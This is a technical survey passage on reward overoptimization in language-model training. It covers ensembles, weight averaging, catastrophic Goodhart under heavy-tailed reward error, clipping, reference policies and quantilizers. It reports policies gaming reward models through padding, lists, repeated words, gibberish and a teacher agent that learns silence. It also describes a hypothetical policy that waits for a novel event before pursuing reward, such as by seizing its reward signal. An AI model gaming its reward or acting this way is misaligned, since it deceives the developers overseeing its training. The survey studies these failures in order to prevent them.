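Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task was writing summaries that stay true to a news article. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

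The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but two models with different pretraining picked different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of models with different pretraining also did better. With the largest reward models and best-of-64, the chosen summaries beat ordinary ones in 90.0 percent of comparisons for ensembles with different pretraining seeds, 87.3 percent for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3 percent for single models. These ensembles used the mean of their members' rewards, which usually worked as well as the more cautious rules or better.

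Reinforcement learning optimized the policies further and showed the limits of the ensembles. The table gives a larger reward model's scores for the assistant task with the smallest reward models, again using the mean.

| KL coefficient β | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
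| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

When the KL penalty is strong, the choice of reward model hardly matters. As the penalty weakens, results decline first with the single reward model and last with the ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, but they eventually decline with all three. The decline was greater when measured by a second judge, a prompted language model not trained on the preference data, than when measured by the larger reward model. A judge trained on the same comparisons probably shares some of the errors it is meant to detect.

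The researchers then looked for particular exploits. In the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers in the data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries from models trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements. Training against the ensemble produced all of these changes because every member rewarded them.

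No rule for combining scores can prevent this, because the members share part of their error. Each member's error can be written as X_i = S + E_i, where S is common to all members and E_i is its own. Averaging shrinks the contribution of the E_i but leaves S unchanged. If half of the error variance is common, five members reduce the total by 40 percent, and no number of members can reduce it by more than half. S also cancels out of every difference between members, so it does not affect the variance across members' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty on responses far from their training data, where members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way, and training moves the policy toward such responses.

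Later work has repeated the finding with language models as judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve school mathematics problems from the verdicts of several evaluators. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that doubts shared by all the judges remain when their verdicts are combined, and that a model trained on such verdicts learns to refuse. It also cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes, so using judges from several companies may add less independence than it seems to.

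The largest recent success comes from outside language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combined disagreement within an ensemble with disagreement among human annotators, and reduced reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6 percent in decision-making and simulated control tasks. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the minimum rule to direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. It trains several policies, computes the reward that each one implies, and uses the lowest.

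### Averaging weights in place of scores

A five-member ensemble has to run five networks to score each response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the members' weights into a single network. This works only if the members start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights close enough to average.

Averaging the members' weights also reduces the influence of features that few of them learned. Ramé and colleagues show in a simplified classifier that if each training run learns a feature with probability p, the feature's influence is proportional to p when scores are averaged and to p² when weights are averaged. A feature that 90 percent of runs learn therefore has about 20 times the influence of one that 20 percent learn under weight averaging, compared with 4.5 times under score averaging. Accidental patterns, such as memorized labelling mistakes,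 have less influence as a result. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged network reproduced fewer of the false labels than an ensemble that averaged scores, and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

A policy trained with the average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single model in 79.4 percent of comparisons. Averaging ten reward models delayed the decline further but did not raise the peak. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the training data, so the test could not reveal errors in its labelling standards.

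A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on response length, the average will too. The averaged network also gives no measure of how much the members disagree. And the members must share their pretraining, whereas in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles helped most when their members were pretrained separately.

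### The worst case over all correlated rewards

To guard against shared errors, a developer has to consider rewards that no member of the ensemble represents. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. The set includes rewards that penalize long answers, even if every trained reward model scores long answers higher.

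With the proxy U rescaled to have mean zero and variance one under π₀, the worst case has an exact formula:

ρ·E[U] − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − E[U]²)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance from the reference policy that penalizes large increases in probability more than KL does. The term under the last square root measures how much of the policy's movement is not explained by its gain in proxy reward. An adversary can assign bad outcomes to that part without changing the correlation. If the true reward is in the set and the policy only does things the reference policy sometimes does, the true gain, in standard deviations, is at least the formula's value.

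The deduction is zero if each response's probability changes linearly with its score, whereas the KL penalty makes probabilities change exponentially. In the earlier example with a good answer, a plain answer and a rare exploit, ρ is 0.88. The policy that maximizes the formula gives the good answer 98.4 percent of the time and the exploit 1.6 percent. Its true utility is 1.89, compared with 0.79 for the best KL coefficient. The exploit becomes 16 times as likely, which does little harm because it started at one in a thousand. The example overstates how well the method would work in practice, since a developer would not know ρ exactly.

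Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring and watering tomatoes, and in RLHF with a proxy of 70 million parameters and a true reward model of 8 billion. Their method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalizes χ² alone, and was competitive on true reward. A reward-model ensemble, which they tried only in RLHF, improved little on the reference policy. The worst-case comparison favours their method because it is trained to maximize worst-case reward. They chose ρ by trying several values, and the chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A low ρ makes the policy cautious everywhere, but the guarantee no longer holds if ρ is too high.

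### Noisy measures and weak bonuses

Economists also advise weaker rewards where measurement is noisier. With a slope of 1 and a risk aversion of 1/β, Holmstrom and Milgrom's risk premium is the variance divided by 2β, the same deduction that Hahami and colleagues derive. But that premium reflects an employee's dislike of uncertain income, and a language model has no income.

The timing of the noise also differs. An employee's luck with the measure comes after the work is done, so the employee can't influence it by choosing how to work. A trained reward model's errors are fixed before the policy starts to learn, and the same response gets the same wrong score every time. The policy can therefore learn to produce responses that the model scores too highly, which gives even a risk-neutral designer reason to discount uncertain scores.

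A smaller bonus would not correct such errors. Halving the first member's scores in the table gives the exploit 4.5 and the good answer 2.5, so the exploit still ranks higher, and multiplying the scores by any other positive number would also keep it there. An ensemble can reverse the order because it reduces the reward for each response separately, and reduces it very little where the members agree. An employer could do something similar by having three appraisers grade each piece of work and basing the bonus on the lowest grade.

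Adding appraisers does not help with qualities that none of them can judge. If a school replaced one test of basic skills with five, pupils who had memorized the answers to one test would fail the others. But teachers would still have no reason to spend time on curiosity or creative thinking, and might spend even less time on them if the bonus depended on all five tests.

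## Heavy-tailed reward error and the failure of small KL budgets

A KL budget limits what a policy can gain from reward errors only if very large errors are rare enough. When proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviation σ, a policy with a budget of K nats can raise average proxy reward by at most σ·√(2K), so a tiny budget allows only a tiny gain. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, policies within any nonzero budget can reach arbitrarily high average proxy reward, while their true utility may be no better than the reference policy's.

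A reward is heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) as x grows. A reward whose tail shrinks like 1/x² is heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential rewards are light-tailed.

### Why extreme rewards cost so little divergence

The proof constructs the policy directly. Choose a threshold t and let p be the reference policy's probability of a score above t. The new policy gives those responses a total probability of c/t and scales down all the others to make room. Within each of the two groups, the proportions stay as they were. Responses above the threshold score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. The divergence is

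KL = (c/t)·log((c/t)/p) + (1 − c/t)·log((1 − c/t)/(1 − p))

The second term vanishes as t grows. The first is at most (c/t)·log(1/p). For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the first term also vanishes, while the gain in reward remains at least c.

Take a Pareto distribution in which a score exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1. Its mean is 2, and the scores above any threshold t average 2t. With c = 10, the construction gives:

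| Threshold t | Reference probability of a higher score | New probability | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 22 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 |

If the reward is normal with σ = 1, its mean can rise by at most 0.41 for a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, and by at most 0.017 for 0.00015 nats. The exponential distribution is the boundary case. If a score exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the same construction with c = 10 requires about 10 nats however high the threshold t is, because log(1/p) grows as fast as t.

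A second theorem shows that if the reward is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence always limits the gain, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Dymetman's identity gives a short proof. For any β at which Z, the average of exp(U/β) under π₀, is finite, no policy within K nats of π₀ can have an average reward above β·K + β·log Z. Such a β exists exactly when the reward is light-tailed.

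The third theorem extends the construction to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each token adds to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished response. A policy can therefore produce any distribution over finished responses by picking each next token with the right conditional probability. The construction multiplies the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor, so the divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between their reward distributions.

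### What happens to true utility

Suppose true utility V is light-tailed but the reward error X makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed. Then there are policies whose average proxy reward can grow without limit even as their KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero. By the second theorem, their average V in this limit is no higher than the reference policy's. This result is called catastrophic Goodhart, and it does not require X and V to be independent.

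The theorem implies less harm than the name suggests. If V lies within a range of width R, a budget of K nats can change its average by at most R·√(K/2), in either direction. For 0.00015 nats, that is less than 1 percent of the range. The policy in the table's last row behaves like the reference policy in 99,999 responses out of 100,000, so a small budget still preserves what the model could already do, but it does not ensure that optimization achieves anything. The harm could still be large if the remaining responses do enormous damage, since a system that answers a million requests would produce about ten of them.

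Larger budgets do not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. As exploits become more extreme, exploiting more often raises proxy reward more than improving quality does. Suppose true utility V is normal with σ = 1, the error is Pareto and independent of V, and the budget is 1 nat. Using the whole budget on quality raises V by 1.41. Using it all on responses whose error exceeds a million makes them about 4 percent of the total and raises average proxy reward to about 85,000. Training on the proxy would not then move a tenth of the budget from exploits to quality, because that would lose about 8,000 points of proxy reward, even though it would gain 0.45 points of true utility.

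With a fixed penalty β instead of a budget, a heavy-tailed reward has no best policy, because the objective can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues think that both reward and divergence would then most likely grow during training, so true utility could grow too. They expect a worse result if the designer first passes average reward through a bounded function. The reward is then bounded, the policy can get nearly all of it with almost no divergence, and the penalty favours the policies closest to π₀.

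### When the errors are independent of utility

The fourth theorem is more encouraging. It shows that if X and V are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average true utility of the best policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The multiplier exp(U/β) splits into exp(X/β) and exp(V/β), so when X and V are independent, the policy tilts toward high utility exactly as it would with a perfect reward, and tilts toward high error separately. The tails must be lighter than exponential because the argument relies on an optimal policy existing at every β.

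Kwa and colleagues obtain similar results for a cruder form of optimization, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward is at least t. If true utility V and the error are both normal with σ = 1, the responses kept at t = 10 have an average true utility of about 5, and this average rises with t. If the error is instead the Pareto variable, the average is about 0.2 at t = 10 and 0.002 at t = 1,000.

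The proof for heavy tails considers how the score X + V can exceed a very high threshold t. The utility V rarely supplies nearly all of the score, because its tail is too light. X and V are also rarely both fairly large, because for heavy-tailed variables one huge value is much more likely than two large ones. In almost every case, the error X supplies nearly all of the score. The tail of X is so flat at that height that a response with slightly higher V is hardly more likely to pass, so the selected responses have nearly the same average V as unselected ones.

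In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues drew the error X and the true utility V independently and kept the sample with the highest proxy reward out of up to 65,536. When the error had a finite standard deviation, they made the standard deviation of utility twice as large, which gives a correlation of 0.89 between proxy and true utility. With normal errors, true utility kept rising as the number of samples grew. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined. With the heaviest tail, a Lévy distribution, it never rose noticeably above its starting level.

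Even when the error is light-tailed, true utility can stop growing under selection if the error depends on utility. In a counterexample from the paper, true utility V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The proxy is unbiased at every level of utility, yet selecting for very high scores favors mediocre responses with large errors over excellent ones, because the errors produce very high scores more often than V does. The paper gives the limit of average utility as 0, but it is actually 1, because the mediocre responses with V closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The paper's conclusion that true utility stops growing still holds.

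### Strong, weak and benign forms of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) classifies these outcomes by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top fraction of options by proxy score, as that fraction shrinks toward zero. Goodhart's law is called weak if the correlation approaches zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if the correlation becomes negative, so that further selection does harm.

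Suppose true utility is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it. With an exponential error averaging 0.2, average utility rises to 0.81 and stays there however selective the designer becomes, which is the weak form. With a power-law error, average utility rises at first, then falls back to 0.5, the average for an unselected option. If utility also has a power-law tail, the correlation among the top options approaches 1 when that tail is heavier than the error's and turns negative when it is lighter.

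El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough rule for how selective a designer can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, choosing fewer than the top 49 percent of options may be counterproductive, and choosing only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for many cases. In one of their examples, with power-law utility and error, the rule would set the limit at one option in 256, but utility began to decline only at about one in 4 million.

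In their worst case, the error is not independent of utility. It has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of utility, but its tail is heavier where utility is lower. Selecting for the proxy then drives average utility toward minus infinity, because the worst options produce the most extreme scores. A small KL budget would prevent this particular outcome, since utility in the example has an exponential lower tail and a policy near π₀ can put little probability far into that tail.

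Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more closely and redefine "strong" and "weak" by what happens to the goal. The law is strong if average utility falls to its minimum, and weak if average utility stays below some level short of its maximum. They add a benign form, in which the correlation among top options falls to zero but utility still rises to its maximum.

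They find the benign form for jointly normal utility and error whenever utility varies more than the error, regardless of the correlation between the two. Average utility when the proxy exceeds a high threshold m is about m times Cov(V, U)/Var(U), the slope of a regression of utility on the proxy. This result does not extend to light-tailed errors in general. The counterexample of Kwa and colleagues uses only normal errors, but the spread of those errors depends on utility, so V and X are not jointly normal.

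Their heavy-tailed case shows how much it matters how error depends on utility. Utility is exponential with mean 1, and large errors occur mainly where utility is close to zero. If the error has the 1/x² tail of the Pareto example, average utility falls from 1 to about 0.0001 among options with proxy scores above 100. With a 1/x³ tail, it falls to about 0.000001. The lighter tail makes the outcome worse here because a large error is then stronger evidence of low utility.

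### Whether training would find such policies

The first theorem shows that some policies exploit reward error with very little KL divergence from the reference policy, but it doesn't show that any training method finds them. Best-of-n sampling doesn't. In the Pareto example, it needs about 154 samples and a KL divergence of 4 nats to reach an average of 22, although a policy within 0.00015 nats does equally well. Reinforcement learning also has to sample a response before it can reward it, and no training run would sample one that the reference policy writes once in a trillion attempts.

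Training can still reach such responses by small steps if the reward rises along the way. Kwa and colleagues showed this with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They treated an ordinary reward model as true utility and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. PPO adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers designed the error themselves and did not limit the reward, and they note that other settings could have prevented the result.

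### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

No real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed, because a model that takes texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

The experiments tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were close to normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. On 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B, a more realistic reference policy, Starling's scores were also close to normal.

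Because random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, they also used an automated search that raises a text's reward by changing it token by token. The best text scored 2.24, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this text 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only responses whose rewards rank in about the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's. The exploits in the theorem raise average reward a lot with little divergence, but this one cannot because its probability under Llama is far too low for the reward it brings.

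Later measurements mostly agree. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models each prompt's scores as a mixture of two normal distributions. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) collects 5,000 scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for each of two partial solutions to a math problem and finds that the upper tail closely follows a normal curve. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

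Estimates of tail heaviness are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tails of toxicity scores for text from language models. The usual index is 0 for an exponential tail and 0.5 for a tail of 1/x². With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Scores confined between 0 and 1 also gave indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which fell to roughly zero or below after Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and looked further into the tail. The reward scores that Kwa and colleagues measured had no such ceiling, and Zhou considers their light-tailed finding consistent with the corrected results.

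Whether rewards are heavy-tailed depends on the scale of the scores as well as their ranking. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt after converting rewards r between 0 and 1 to 1/(1 − r), which turns a reward of 0.999 into 1,000. A heavy tail on the converted scale reflects how the original scores crowd near the maximum, but it would allow catastrophic Goodhart only if the developer also trained on the converted scores.

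Zhang and colleagues used the same fact to create heavy tails deliberately. They raised each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. This leaves every comparison between two responses unchanged, so the altered reward is exactly as accurate as the original on held-out comparisons. Policies trained on the altered rewards with a KL penalty first improved and then collapsed, as measured by a stronger reward model. Part of the effect may come from the larger size of the rewards rather than the shape of their tail. An eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561, so the same β restrains training much less.

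These measurements do not cover the responses that a heavily optimized policy writes. A sample of 30,000 contains little information about responses rarer than one in 30,000, and training can lead a policy to write much rarer ones. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), policies trained against a top-ranked reward model produced nonsense that outscored GPT-5's reference answers at least 97.6 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained policies to attack a reward model in this way under a KL penalty, and found more extreme high scores than a normal distribution would produce. But the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy, so extreme scores from a trained policy do not show that its premise holds.

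### Overoptimization without heavy tails

If reward errors were light-tailed and independent of utility, true utility should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are dependent. They also consider it possible that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the OpenAI models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails than open ones.

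Evidence for dependence comes from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They scored 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and programming problems with six recent reward models. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance. If both groups are normal, a designer who takes the best of a few samples mostly benefits from the higher average, while one who takes the best of very many mostly gets wrong answers from the wider distribution. The two effects balance at roughly

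n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) responses. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, the balance comes at about 23 samples. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, it comes at about 3,000.

Training with a KL penalty has the same weakness. When scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, a reward strength of λ = 1/β multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by exp(−λ + 0.48λ²). These odds are lowest near β = 1, return to their starting level at β = 0.48, and are 3.7 times that level at β = 1/3. Overoptimization can therefore occur even when scores within each group are normally distributed.

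### A small bonus and an enormous payoff

In Holmström's padding example, cutting the bonus to a tenth also cuts the padding to a tenth, so a weak incentive protects the employer. A small KL budget gives no such protection when reward errors are heavy-tailed. In the Pareto example, an exploit with a threshold of a million requires far less divergence than one with a threshold of a thousand and yields the same average reward.

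Cutting the bonus then does not remove the incentive to exploit reward errors. At β = 1,000, equivalent to a very small bonus, the exploit with a threshold of a million still gains 20 points of reward for a penalty of 0.15. The penalty outweighs the gain once β exceeds about 130,000, but an exploit with a threshold of a billion remains worthwhile until β reaches about 90 million. Similarly, a trader who receives 0.1% of reported profits could still make a million dollars by faking a billion-dollar profit. Only a wage that does not depend on reported profits removes this incentive, and the equivalent for a language model is no reward training.

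Heavy-tailed reward error is a serious problem for treating the KL penalty as a weak incentive. The problem does not arise in Holmstrom and Milgrom's models because they assume that the cost of effort rises quickly enough to outweigh any bonus. The KL penalty does not rise quickly enough to outweigh the enormous score that an unlikely response can receive.

### Capped bonuses and clipped rewards

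An employer can respond by capping the bonus, and a developer by capping, or clipping, the reward. A clipped reward cannot be heavy-tailed. If its range has width R, a budget of K nats raises its average by at most R·√(K/2), whatever the distribution. For the Pareto reward the true limits are much lower than that:

| Reward under the reference policy | Largest gain for 0.08 nats | Largest gain for 0.00015 nats |
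|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 1 | 0.41 | 0.017 |
| Pareto, clipped at 100 | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| Pareto, unclipped | unlimited | unlimited |

Clipping thus makes a small KL budget effective again. Experiments support combining the two. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered proxy reward but improved the policy's win rate, and lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. A developer can also limit the policy instead of the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that capping how much more likely any action can become still yields some gain in true utility when the errors are heavy-tailed.

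Clipping rewards hides important differences between outcomes when true value is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real goal is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping removes the agent's incentive to distinguish a large gain or loss from an even larger one. Suppose a strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 200 on the remaining day. It loses about 1 per day on average, but if the developer clips daily rewards to between −10 and 10, it appears to earn 0.89 per day. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 without adverse effects.

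Catastrophic Goodhart comes from the upper tail of the reward error, so a developer can clip only gains and let large losses count in full, which avoids the trading error. But the agent will still undervalue a research project or investment that usually fails and occasionally pays a thousand times its cost, just as a capped bonus gives a salesperson no extra reason to pursue an exceptionally large order.

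El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results on power laws suggest when clipping is worth the information it discards. If the errors have a heavier tail than true utility, the highest scores are mostly mistakes, and clipping loses little of value. If true utility has the heavier tail, the highest scores are the most trustworthy, and clipping discards the best information in the measure. The developer can't tell which case applies from the proxy's distribution alone, and so has to examine some of the highest-scoring responses directly.

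## The choice of reference policy and of distance measure

Clipping limits how much reward a policy can get from an exploit. A developer can also leave the reward as it is and change the penalty, either by choosing a better reference policy or by using a stricter measure of distance from it.

A KL penalty, like a flat wage, tends to preserve existing behaviour, so it works only as well as that behaviour. Training that raises the rate of a harmful answer to one in two requires a KL divergence of only 0.51 nats if the reference policy gives that answer one time in ten, compared with 6.2 nats if it does so one time in a million.

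### A model that predicts a trusted person

A language model's reference policy is usually a predictor of what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that keeping a policy close to such a predictor gives much less protection than keeping it close to what people would actually write.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to a model that closely imitates a person and still be far from the person. Suppose a trusted person would never delete a customer's files. A model trained on this person's work does not rule out deletion, and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitation is excellent by the usual standard, since the person's divergence from the model is 0.001 nats. A policy that deletes the files one time in ten has a divergence of only 0.37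 nats from the model, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap remains even for an ideal predictor. They use Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every program that might be generating the person's behaviour. A program L bits long starts with weight 2^(−L), so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs lose weight when they predict the record badly.

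For any program that fits the record so far, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the record equally well, and the second is longer only by the code that describes the event, the reward and the search for a good plan. If that code takes 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore keeps its total KL divergence from the predictor within about 14 nats (the natural logarithm of a million), however long it runs. Nearly all of this divergence arises at the switch, because the predictor then starts to assign high probability to the new behaviour.

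The size of this bound does not depend on how careful the trusted person was. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

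The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, but an agent would still have to be capable enough to find it. The result also depends on near-maximal reward having a short description, which is plausible when an agent can seize control of its own reward signal but less so when high reward requires many specialized skills. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but Cohen and colleagues reply that it formalizes very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about better predictors in general.

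### An experiment with a silent teacher

To test part of the argument, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, played the student and served as the reference policy. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. The researchers could not find a fixed KL coefficient that worked, because it either prevented learning or stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy. So they built the policy to keep its total divergence over a 256-token conversation within a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats.

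An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5. The agent, acting as the teacher, learned that if it sends empty messages, the student tends to do the same, which reliably earns 0.5 per turn. With a KL budget of 20 nats, it used much of the budget early to establish this pattern, and also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it established the pattern only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85 percent.

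A policy that always does something people do less than once in 22,000 conversations is more than 10 nats from human behavior, because e^10 is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think that real teachers are silent in this way even less often, which would put the policy further from human behavior than from the model. This is a reasonable guess about the training data. The experiment does not test whether high-reward behavior is generally simple, since silence happened to get a high reward under this particular reward function.

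In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat policy was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat policy was silent more often, although both had fewer nats available per token. This result gives better support to the idea that a policy incurs the divergence only once. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure the divergence over a whole interaction instead of per token.

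### A reference policy that asks for help

As a remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three plausible models assign 2 percent, 0.5 percent and zero to deleting the files, the imitator assigns zero. This applies the minimum rule for reward-model ensembles to the reference policy.

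A large enough set includes the correct model of the person with high probability. When it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's divergence from the person is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. Such a policy also never takes an action that the person would never take.

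The lowest probabilities add up to less than one whenever the models disagree, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda proved earlier that the cubes of these help probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare. Until then, the developer gives up reward on every task where the agent stops to ask. Cohen and colleagues also accept that avoiding inhuman behaviour may prevent some superhuman performance.

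Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a language model. An ensemble of predictors might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. Language models trained on similar text could all give some probability to an action that the trusted person would never take, so the minimum across the ensemble would also be positive.

### How the measure of distance treats rare events

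A better reference policy makes harmful responses rarer. How much protection that gives depends on the measure of distance. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a billion under π₀ and training raises it to 1 percent. The KL divergence is

0.01·log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99·log(0.99/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 0.15 nats

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/π₀ itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

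χ² = E_π[π/π₀] − 1

For the same change, the chi-squared divergence is 0.01²/10⁻⁹ + 0.99² − 1, or about 100,000. Each time the policy produces a response that has become ten million times as likely, the KL penalty is 16 and the chi-squared penalty is ten million.

Some distance measures constrain the policy less than KL does. Total variation distance measures only how much probability has moved. Under a limit of 1 percentage point, a policy can move 1 percent of its probability to the highest-scoring response, even one that π₀ would never produce and any KL limit would forbid. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy reward.

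### Three limits on expected harm

Let c be the harm that a response does, which is zero or more, and let E₀[c] be its average under the reference policy. The simplest way to limit E_π[c] is to limit how much more likely any response can become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a policy of this kind, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as choosing at random from the top fraction q of actions, drawn from a base distribution such as the actions a human might take and ranked by expected utility. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so

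E_π[c] ≤ E₀[c]/q

A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent causes at most 100 times as much expected harm as the base distribution π₀. The developer needs to know only that π₀ does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

A limit on chi-squared divergence gives a second bound. The change in average harm equals the average under π₀ of (π/π₀ − 1) times (c − E₀[c]). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two factors' standard deviations, which gives

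E_π[c] ≤ E₀[c] + √(χ²·Var₀(c))

The variance of harm under π₀ must be finite. If it is infinite, policies within any chi-squared budget above zero can do unlimited average harm.

For KL, Dymetman's identity with harm in place of reward gives, for every positive s,

E_π[c] ≤ (K + log E₀[exp(s·c)])/s

As with reward in catastrophic Goodhart, a KL budget limits the rise in average harm only if harm has light tails. Suppose harm exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Its standard deviation is 0.87, so a chi-squared budget of 1 lets average harm rise by at most 0.87, while any positive KL budget allows an unlimited rise.

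The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. The table compares what other policies could do within each of these limits. The gain is in standard deviations, for a proxy reward that is normally distributed under π₀.

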